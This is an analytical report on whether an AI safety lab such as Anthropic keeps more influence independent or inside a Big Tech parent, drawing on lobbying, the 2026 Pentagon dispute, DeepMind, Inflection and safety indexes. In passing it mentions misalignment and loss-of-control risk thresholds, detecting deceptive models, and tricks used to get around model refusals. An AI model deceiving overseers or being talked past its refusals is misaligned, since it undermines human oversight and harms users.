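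On December 7, Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. His November essay proposed much more than the draft, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. If the essay reflects the company's real position, its lobbyists were asking Congress for considerably less.

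An independent lab therefore has its own interests, which can lead it to ask for weaker laws even without a parent company. Anthropic's reputation for safety did give its critics some leverage, because the company relies on that reputation to recruit and had to answer them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Fortune (2024) reported that, even before the SB 1047 vote, some people worried that AI regulation would favour a few large developers, including Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for the wave of state AI laws. Sacks had every reason to exaggerate, but even he, one of Anthropic's fiercest opponents, thought its lobbying worked.

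The terms Anthropic asked for only partly fit the charge that it wants to crush start-ups. SB 1047 applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and SB 53 exempts smaller companies, so most of the burden falls on Anthropic and its largest rivals. In 2024 Anthropic also wanted officials to be able to raise the computing threshold, which would have exempted more developers, whereas a company trying to crush start-ups would have wanted the rules to cover more of them.

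Anthropic could still gain an advantage over large rivals. It already published a framework and reports on its models, so it would spend less to comply with a law requiring them than a company starting from nothing. But the same would be true of any safety-focused lab that tried to make its own practices compulsory, whatever its motives. The leaked bill supports the charge even less, because it would have protected Anthropic's competitors from the government too.

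Politicians may nonetheless prefer supporters who don't sell frontier AI models. When Wiener's office put out a press release of endorsements to encourage Newsom to sign SB 53, it quoted professors, start-up founders and campaigners, but nobody from Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill earlier that month. One press release is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if Wiener thought a frontier developer's praise would sound self-interested.

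### Does commercial success buy a hearing?

Anthropic has long argued that a leading company is included in policy discussions in Washington. Amodei and Cimino both say that congressional offices asked for the legislative text. That would support Anthropic's argument, but both were defending themselves when they said it.

Better evidence comes from outside the company. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyberattack abilities had motivated her to back a federal bill, according to LawAI, a legal research group. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were close to proposing their own bill in October 2026 when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). Few companies can delay a bill backed by the Senate majority leader. Whether the delay was good for safety depends on what Anthropic was asking for.

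A successful lab can also fund political campaigns. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group backing candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First's main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million. An OpenAI executive had helped launch Leading the Future with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had led the opposition to SB 1047.

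A lab doesn't need commercial success to change the law, though. Encode and two other advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and they had no model to sell. A warning can also reach Congress without coming from an independent company. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some lawmakers took notice in September 2026 when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A researcher resigning from Google could have given the same warning.

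A lab absorbed by Google would have far more lobbyists behind it than Anthropic has, but they would argue for Google's positions. The lab would be less able to use its greater access to lawmakers for its own purposes.

New California bills would test Anthropic's independence more severely. SB 27, introduced on December 7, would limit how much computing power developers use for AI research and make them wait before using new models in that research, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It could also let the state limit how fast AI advances. Amodei has promised to lobby on state and federal laws himself. SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic was already doing, but SB 27 could slow the company's growth and reduce how much computing power it buys from Amazon and Google.

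## What did the 2026 Pentagon dispute show about an independent lab's power to refuse?

Anthropic risked annoying its investors when it argued for AI laws, but it risked far more in February 2026, when it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude without restrictions. The government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and from every business that works with the military, including those that supply Anthropic's computers.

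Both sides had to submit evidence in court, so outsiders know more about Anthropic's refusal than about almost anything else it has done for safety. The refusal is weaker evidence than it first appears that a safety-focused lab has to be independent, because OpenAI was independent too and announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic.

### What Anthropic refused

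Anthropic was working with the military before the dispute. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

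In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can buy location records from data brokers, and a promise to obey the law might not stop it from using an AI model to turn millions of those records into a history of where each person has been.

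Other AI companies faced the same demand as Anthropic. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy ordering the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on an online forum, quotes the strategy as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the government, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in public on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

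Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the written restrictions it was defending. By refusing, it withheld permission, which would not have stopped an official determined to ignore the restrictions, though it might have made a more cautious one hesitate.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that military operations become uncertain if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Under Secretary Emil Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A military planner could still reasonably worry about such a supplier, but the Pentagon could have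 bought from another one.

### The penalties

On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Hegseth's announcement went much further than cancelling a contract. Taken literally, it would have stopped Amazon and Google from renting computers to Anthropic, because both do business with the military. The founders' control over the company's votes would not have prevented that.

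The formal designations that followed in March were narrower. They barred Anthropic's products from certain military systems and procurements but did not ban every contractor from dealing with the company. Even so, Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for nonmilitary work with the Food and Drug Administration.

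### Two courts, two answers

In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) explains that the Pentagon issued two designations, each under a different law. The company therefore had to sue in two places and got opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
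| Early ruling | March 26: blocks the penalties | April 8: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: mostly for Anthropic | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |
| Why the judges thought the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Some of her strongest evidence was that Michael, a Pentagon official, had called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat in a memo dated March 2, then emailed Amodei two days later to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

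A week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation remained in force, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it that month.

The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law behind this designation does not require a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had argued that it cannot switch Claude off remotely. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

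Every AI developer shapes its models through training, and the government had conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The majority's reading would therefore probably let the Pentagon designate any developer that insisted on its own limits. Judge Karen Henderson similarly warned in her dissent that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

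The D.C. ruling left the California one intact because the two laws define the risk differently. Anthropic can still work with other agencies. MeriTalk explained after the first rulings in April that defence contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere.

Neither case is over. The government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's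 Case Next?*, 2026).

### Whether rivals followed

Sam Altman announced OpenAI's Pentagon agreement on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three "red lines" that prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as scoring citizens' behaviour. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* reports that OpenAI told the government Anthropic did not deserve the supply chain label.

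OpenAI's first two red lines cover the same subjects as Anthropic's two restrictions, and OpenAI published them during the public dispute over those restrictions. Anthropic therefore very likely influenced what OpenAI said. It is much less clear whether Anthropic influenced what the Pentagon may do with OpenAI's models.

Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered no proof of its limits. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won the work.

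Altman's wording partly supports the critics. He wrote that the Pentagon already "reflects" OpenAI's principles "in law and policy". If the agreement only repeats existing law, it does not prevent the surveillance that worried Amodei, which is legal because lawmakers did not foresee it. Altman also promised "human responsibility for the use of force". An officer can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets, so that phrase need not rule out the use Anthropic refused.

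OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier one. This could be true, since Anthropic had no means of enforcing its terms once the Pentagon had the model. A weaker promise backed by technical controls might protect people better than a stronger promise without them. Outsiders would need to see the full contract, and have some way to check how the Pentagon follows it, to know which company's limits are more effective.

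Hegseth's January order applied the same demand to any new contract with Google or xAI. He told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline. A year earlier, in February 2025, Google had removed its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

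Rivals therefore moved towards Anthropic's position mainly in wording, as one would expect when a very large customer was punishing the company with the safeguard and rewarding those without it. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment, so other contractors may have learned from the penalties to avoid public disagreements with the Pentagon.

Employees at rival companies were more willing to take Anthropic's side. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 30 people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief supporting Anthropic. They warned that the penalties would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers. Their support shows that the dispute reached the people Anthropic hopes to influence, but they signed in a personal capacity and did not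 commit their employers to anything.

Businesses worried about being associated with Anthropic, but enough consumers downloaded Claude that weekend to make it the top free app in Apple's US App Store. Downloads put only weak pressure on OpenAI, because people can install Claude and still use ChatGPT.

### What the cloud companies did

Microsoft supported Anthropic most openly. It builds Claude into products it sells to the Pentagon, and on March 10 it filed a brief asking the California court for a temporary pause. Microsoft (2026) argued that contractors would have to start rebuilding their products at once, although the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude. Microsoft added that the government had never publicly used this power against an American company.

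In the brief, Microsoft also opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or to "start a war without human control". The second limit is much narrower than Anthropic's. A drone that finds and kills people on its own, in a war that humans started, would break Anthropic's rule but not Microsoft's. Microsoft asked for time to negotiate and pointed to OpenAI's agreement as a sign that a deal was possible, but it did not argue that Anthropic was right to refuse.

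Amazon and Google were more cautious. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the D.C. case, and its docket lists no brief from Amazon, Google or Microsoft under its own name. But four technology trade associations filed in support of Anthropic, including TechNet, which had fought California's SB 1047 when Amazon and Google were members. Filing through a trade association lets companies object without challenging the Pentagon alone.

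It mattered more to Anthropic that all three kept doing business with it. In early March, each told customers that it would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They were protecting their own sales, and Amazon and Google were also protecting their stakes in Anthropic. Still, Hegseth had announced a ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, and no court had yet ruled against it. If the companies had obeyed him for even a few weeks, Anthropic might have had to accept his terms, so its ability to refuse depended partly on decisions made at Amazon and Google.

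### Could a lab with a parent company have refused?

If Google had owned Anthropic in February 2026, the Pentagon's letter, as worded, could have excluded Google's own cloud services and software from military systems. The letter covered products from Anthropic's "subsidiaries and affiliates", and US procurement rules generally treat a parent company as an affiliate. Google's executives would have had to weigh two restrictions on Claude against all of Google's business with the Pentagon. Most of them would also have been less personally attached to the restrictions than the founders who wrote them.

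But Google would have been harder to punish. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. Replacing a major cloud provider would take much longer and disrupt far more of the department's work, so a threat to do it would be less believable. Google also makes enough profit from other customers to absorb the loss of a contract and fight a long court case. A parent company has more to lose by refusing, but the government may be less willing to punish it.

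A Big Tech company can also refuse the Pentagon, as Google did in 2018. After thousands of its employees protested, it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. But the pressure came from Google's own staff, and the government did not threaten to blacklist the company. Google then adopted the pledge on weapons that it dropped in 2025. That reversal shows that a parent company can change the policy its lab works under, although Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the post announcing the change, so the lab's leadership at least publicly accepted it.

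The capability of Anthropic's models gave it a source of strength other than its independence. In April, while the Pentagon's designation was still in force, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying its Mythos model. By May the government was defending the designation in court while working out how to use Mythos against cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Officials wanted Mythos for what it could do, so they would have wanted it just as much from a subsidiary of Google. They would have been much less interested in an independent lab whose models were a year behind.

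Independence did let people who cared about the restrictions make the decision. Hegseth gave Amodei three days to answer, and he answered in two. If he had run a subsidiary, he would have had to persuade the parent company's executives within those three days to risk their other contracts, and he could not have published his refusal without their permission. Altman had the same freedom and used it to make a deal, so an independent lab's willingness to refuse depends heavily on who runs it.

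## Would a safety-focused lab keep its influence inside a Big Tech parent?

Google DeepMind has spent twelve years inside Google, so there is a long record of what an absorbed lab can do. It has continued to develop safety methods that competitors use. It has done worse at things that could cost Google money or embarrass it, such as publishing safety reports on time, although independent labs have sometimes failed in the same way.

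### What DeepMind contributed from inside Google

In 2017, three years after the purchase, DeepMind researchers and a team at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei published a way to train AI on human preferences. A person watches two short clips of an AI system attempting a task and picks the better one. A second program learns to score clips so that its scores match people's choices. If it gives the two clips total scores of *A* and *B*, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

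*P* = *e*ᴬ / (*e*ᴬ + *e*ᴮ)

A one-point lead means about a 73 percent chance. The developers then train the AI system to earn high scores. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI and Anthropic later used versions of this method to train ChatGPT and Claude. Few safety techniques have spread further, and Google's ownership of DeepMind did not stop it from spreading. But DeepMind shares the credit with OpenAI, and companies adopted the method largely because it made chatbots more useful. A technique that reduced a company's sales would be a harder test of DeepMind's influence.

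DeepMind researchers also led a May 2023 paper that urged developers to test models for dangerous abilities and use the results when deciding whether to train or release them. Their co-authors included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy four months later. A lab inside Google therefore helped develop the ideas behind safety frameworks, though it didn't publish its own framework until a year after the paper.

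Google DeepMind has since extended that framework. The Future of Life Institute credits it with adding manipulation, misalignment and the risks of models that a company uses only internally. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) now also has thresholds for harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code of practice is a more likely explanation for this than borrowing from Google DeepMind, because the code asks developers to assess both risks and both companies signed it.

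Watermarking is a better example of what a large parent adds. Google DeepMind's SynthID hides a signal in AI-generated material so that software can recognise it later. For text, the model uses a secret key to choose among words that would all fit, leaving a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. The lab tested this on nearly 20 million real Gemini responses and found that users rated watermarked answers about as highly as unmarked ones. It then released the text version for anyone to use. A small lab could have invented the method but would have struggled to run that experiment.

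The lab's leaders have also continued to warn about AI. Hassabis said in 2026 that he would support a pause in frontier development. The institute notes that he, Anthropic and OpenAI all attached heavy conditions: several companies in several countries would have to stop together, under terms everyone could verify. None of them had offered to go first when the institute published its index in July. On this subject, the head of an absorbed lab took much the same position as the independent labs.

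### Late and thin safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development, reports that Google's head of product for Gemini had already explained the omission by saying the company considered the release "experimental". But anyone could use the model for free, so the label did little to limit the risk.

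Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". The company promised a fuller technical report, which appeared in late June.

Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to set a timetable for future reports and to name the outside groups that test each model. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. But it told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the March release. Testing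 after release can still uncover problems, but it can't inform the decision to release.

The episode fits the worry that a parent company will put its product schedule ahead of its lab's safety promises. But Google DeepMind builds Gemini itself, and nobody outside the company knows whether the lab or its parent chose the date. Nolan also describes similar lapses at Meta and OpenAI. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had no parent company, and competition seems to have been enough to make all three companies less forthcoming.

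Google may also have narrowed what its researchers can publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to release papers that could help competitors, including by delaying some generative AI papers for six months. Independent labs keep commercial secrets too, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's study of its research. But Google has more businesses to protect, and DeepMind never won the power to overrule its parent, despite negotiating for more autonomy for years after its purchase.

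### How the companies score

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey, which xAI did not return. Its panel graded on the American university scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the panel's grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
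|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall score** | **2.66** | **2.28** | **2.01** | **1.32** | **0.65** |

Google DeepMind matches Anthropic on risk assessment, which covers the tests companies run on their models. It falls furthest behind on governance, where the 1.3-point gap is almost twice the next largest.

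That could result from having a parent company. But one of the four governance indicators is a company's structure and mandate, so Anthropic gets some credit for its legal form, regardless of what that form has achieved. The other three concern whistleblowing, which Google could improve without selling the lab.

The institute also urges Google DeepMind to align its public policy positions with its leaders' safety commitments. It gives OpenAI almost the same advice, so a lab without a parent company can also have a gap between what its leaders say and what its lobbyists ask for.

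The method probably helps Anthropic in two ways. The panel relied mostly on public information, which favours companies that publish a lot, and it could not check most of what the companies reported. It also included people who campaign for stricter AI rules, such as the founder of Encode, which sponsored the California bill that Anthropic endorsed. The institute kept individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether including them affected the results.

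An older scorecard also put Anthropic first. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave it a B- in February 2025, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The group found that ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly met every part of their commitment. Mistral and xAI did no better than Meta, although neither belonged to a Big Tech company.

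A newer index, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), instead rates models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around the refusals. This is useful to someone choosing a model, but a company could score well while hiding its test results and lobbying against safety laws.

These scores can't isolate the effect of ownership. Google DeepMind differs from Anthropic in its founders, age, funding sources and the number of products it serves, as well as in having a parent. Any of these could explain the 0.65-point gap between them. The full list of nine companies doesn't show a clear pattern either. The three with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, have no Big Tech parent. Two Chinese developers make a slightly fairer comparison, because they answer to the same government. Z.ai, an independent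 company, scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's largest technology companies, scored 0.87.

Following one lab before and after a takeover would be more informative. Google bought DeepMind long before the industry had safety frameworks, so the remaining case is Inflection.

### What became of Inflection's promises

Inflection set out its safety commitments in October 2023, in its reply to the British government. *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) described a safety team that did not answer to the product or technical teams and could delay a launch or cancel a feature. A model that failed the company's internal tests could not launch. Inflection also promised to publish a technical safety paper, to release safety documents with every new model, and to open its bug bounty programme to the public by the end of the year.

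Parts of Inflection's policy were stronger than what many larger companies offered, especially the safety team's power to block a launch. But the policy set no capability thresholds, and the company was only beginning to expand its testing for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

Less than five months later, Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff. It agreed to pay about $620 million to license Inflection's models and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated the deal as a merger. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists job offers, the licence, the waiver, a larger line of credit and temporary technical support as parts of the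 deal, but not Inflection's safety policy.

Inflection's safety policy applied to Inflection, but the people who had carried it out now worked for Microsoft. The CMA found that the team could continue its plans for consumer products there, but there is no similar evidence that its safety promises moved with it. Microsoft attributes its own framework to the Seoul commitments, which it had signed separately, so Inflection's policy isn't needed to explain that framework. According to METR, the smaller Inflection that remained had not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

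Inflection is poor evidence that absorption destroys a lab's influence, though, because it had little influence to lose. The CMA concluded that its chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of users and that rivals did not see it as a serious competitor. Those rivals would also have had little reason to match its safety practices. Inflection was struggling to keep up with them, so it might have abandoned some of its promises even if Microsoft had never approached it.

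The lab's public voice survived better than its policy. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and Inflection, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business. In November 2025 he launched a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control. He told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

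Suleyman has more resources at Microsoft than he had at Inflection. In September 2026 he issued a code of conduct for the company's model development that limits its models and sets out who has authority over them. He also called on leading labs to show responsible outsiders how capable their models are. Two days later he publicly attacked the way Anthropic trains Claude, warning that it could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). Microsoft sells products built on Claude, so his criticism did not suit every part of the company.

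Suleyman was more careful about what Microsoft itself would do. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that he declined to say whether the company was involved in an upcoming safety pact. Microsoft was not among the six companies whose leaders signed the White House accord two weeks later. There could be several reasons for this, and an independent chief executive might also have kept negotiations private. But Amodei and Altman could commit their companies to embedded evaluators within days of each other, while Suleyman runs only one part of Microsoft.

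Suleyman's team was also bound by Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which had barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and capped the computing it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). Suleyman called this "a big limitation". The companies agreed to the cap for commercial reasons, but it meant that for more than a year he could not have built a frontier model to demonstrate his ideas about safety.

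### When large companies buy firms with a social mission

Older industries offer more cases. *Can the Virtuous Mouse and the Wealthy Elephant Live Happily Ever After?* (James Austin and Herman Leonard, 2008) examines large companies' purchases of small firms known for their values, including Unilever's purchase of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The buyer is paying partly for the small firm's values, so it has a reason to keep them.

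Ben & Jerry's had better protection than most acquired companies. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed to set up an independent board responsible for the brand's social mission, while Unilever controlled its finances and operations. For years this worked fairly well. Ben & Jerry's kept campaigning on issues such as climate change and moved to Fairtrade ingredients, which raised its costs but suited its image. Unilever seems to have learned something from the deal, since it also accepted a social mission board at Seventh Generation, a household products maker it bought in 2016.

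The arrangement broke down over a subject that affected the rest of Unilever. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several American states responded by selling their pension funds' investments in Unilever. The next year Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the territories. Ben & Jerry's sued, settled, and sued again in 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked its statements about Gaza. Unilever denied this. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying the company had lost its independence.

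Unilever tolerated Ben & Jerry's social mission while the costs stayed within that brand. A safety-focused lab would come into conflict with its parent sooner, because the laws it supports would usually apply to the parent's own AI products. Its customers might also give it less protection. Some shoppers pay extra for ice cream from a company whose politics they like, but businesses choose AI models mostly for performance. Google would therefore lose fewer customers by silencing a lab than Unilever risked by silencing Ben & Jerry's.

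A lab's staff would have more leverage over a parent company than an ice cream maker's staff, who can't easily take the business elsewhere. A few dozen researchers can leave a lab and start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did, so a parent that wants to keep them has to listen to them at least some of the time.

### Which routes would survive

| Route of influence | Likely effect of absorption | Evidence |
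|---|---|---|
| Published techniques | Mostly survives | Rivals adopted training from human preferences while Google owned DeepMind |
| Standards across many products | Could grow | Google tested watermarks on millions of real responses |
| Rivalry for recruits | Weakens | The parent no longer loses staff to the lab |
| Customers and press | Could go either way | The parent has more customers, but there is one company fewer to compare |
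| Published risk reports | Weakens somewhat | Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report, though independent labs have had lapses too |
| Separate positions on laws | Mostly disappears | Google DeepMind has not publicly broken with Google over an AI bill |
| Visible refusals | Mostly disappears | The parent must weigh all its other contracts |

A parent company that lets its researchers publish can still delay a paper, and it has the most reason to do so when the paper would help a competitor. Safety research often avoids this problem, because a method for detecting a deceptive model gives rivals less of an advantage than a method for training a better one. Some safety research also makes models better, as training from human preferences did.

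If Anthropic were part of Google, researchers who chose it over OpenAI would put less pressure on OpenAI, because their reasons would be less clear. Someone who joins a small company despite lower pay or greater risk shows fairly clearly what matters to them, but someone who joins Google might want its chips, salaries or job security. OpenAI's managers could more easily convince themselves that safety had nothing to do with their choice.

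Unlike the other routes, internal standards don't depend on rivals. Suppose Google bought Anthropic and applied Anthropic's filters against biological weapons to every Gemini model. Google's users would have the protection at once, whatever OpenAI did. Anthropic can't order Google to do this today and couldn't after a sale, but its leaders would then be present when Google's executives decided.

The route to influence with the best evidence behind it is also one of those that absorption damages most. Amodei made a public offer to embedded evaluators, and Altman quickly matched it. To make the same offer from inside Google, Amodei would have needed Google's permission to let outsiders read its internal documents and question its staff. Google might have agreed, but probably not that weekend, and perhaps only after its lawyers had reduced the offer to something closer to an ordinary audit.

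### The case for selling

A lab's leaders could still reasonably prefer a parent company, and the simplest reason is money. DeepMind spent years doing research that earned little outside Google, and in 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off about £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. Anthropic has to fund its computing with money from customers and investors. If it delays a model for safety reasons, it loses revenue that it needs to pay its suppliers, whereas a lab inside Google could wait while advertising revenue covered its costs.

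Microsoft's funding appealed to Inflection's staff. According to the CMA, the deal let them keep working on consumer AI using "the necessary financial resources available within Microsoft". A lab that runs out of money loses its influence even if it stays independent, and its best people may move to companies that care less about safety.

The argument that a parent company's secure funding gives a lab more time was more convincing in 2019 than it is now. DeepMind was then mainly a research group, and Google's profits did not depend on what it released. After ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and made the combined lab responsible for Gemini, which now runs across Google's most important products. Google now expects the lab to keep up with OpenAI. It would lose sales and perhaps search users if the lab delayed a release, so secure funding gives the lab less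 time than it once did.

A safety-focused lab that joins a Big Tech parent might gain a lot of influence over one company in exchange for the little influence it tries to have over several competitors. That trade would be worthwhile if the parent's models accounted for a large share of the total danger and its executives usually took the lab's advice. Google is big enough to meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on who runs it, and a lab that sells itself to Google can't choose Google's future executives.

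## Does dependence on Amazon, Google and other partners already weaken the influence?

Anthropic has avoided a takeover, but it does a great deal of business with the companies most able to buy it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent it computers, own shares in it, sell its models to their customers and develop competing AI. If they can already make Anthropic keep quiet or rush out a model, it has lost part of its independence without being sold.

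Anthropic had to describe these ties in the share prospectus it filed in October 2026, so outsiders now know a lot about what its partners could do to it. It is harder to tell whether the ties have changed its behaviour, because companies rarely disclose that they kept quiet about something to please a supplier.

### What each partner gives and gets

| Partner | Stake after the listing | Investment | Minimum Anthropic must spend |
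|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | $18 billion so far, up to $15 billion more | $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | 13.7% | About $10 billion in spring 2026, about $10 billion planned at the listing, more later | $121.3 billion over about seven years |
| Microsoft | Minority stake | $5 billion committed | $44.9 billion by May 2033 |

The figures for the two stakes are Anthropic's projections from just before the listing, reported in *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Amazon's investment to date. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes the spending minimums from an amended prospectus. Fortune reported Microsoft's commitment and $10 billion from the chip designer Nvidia.

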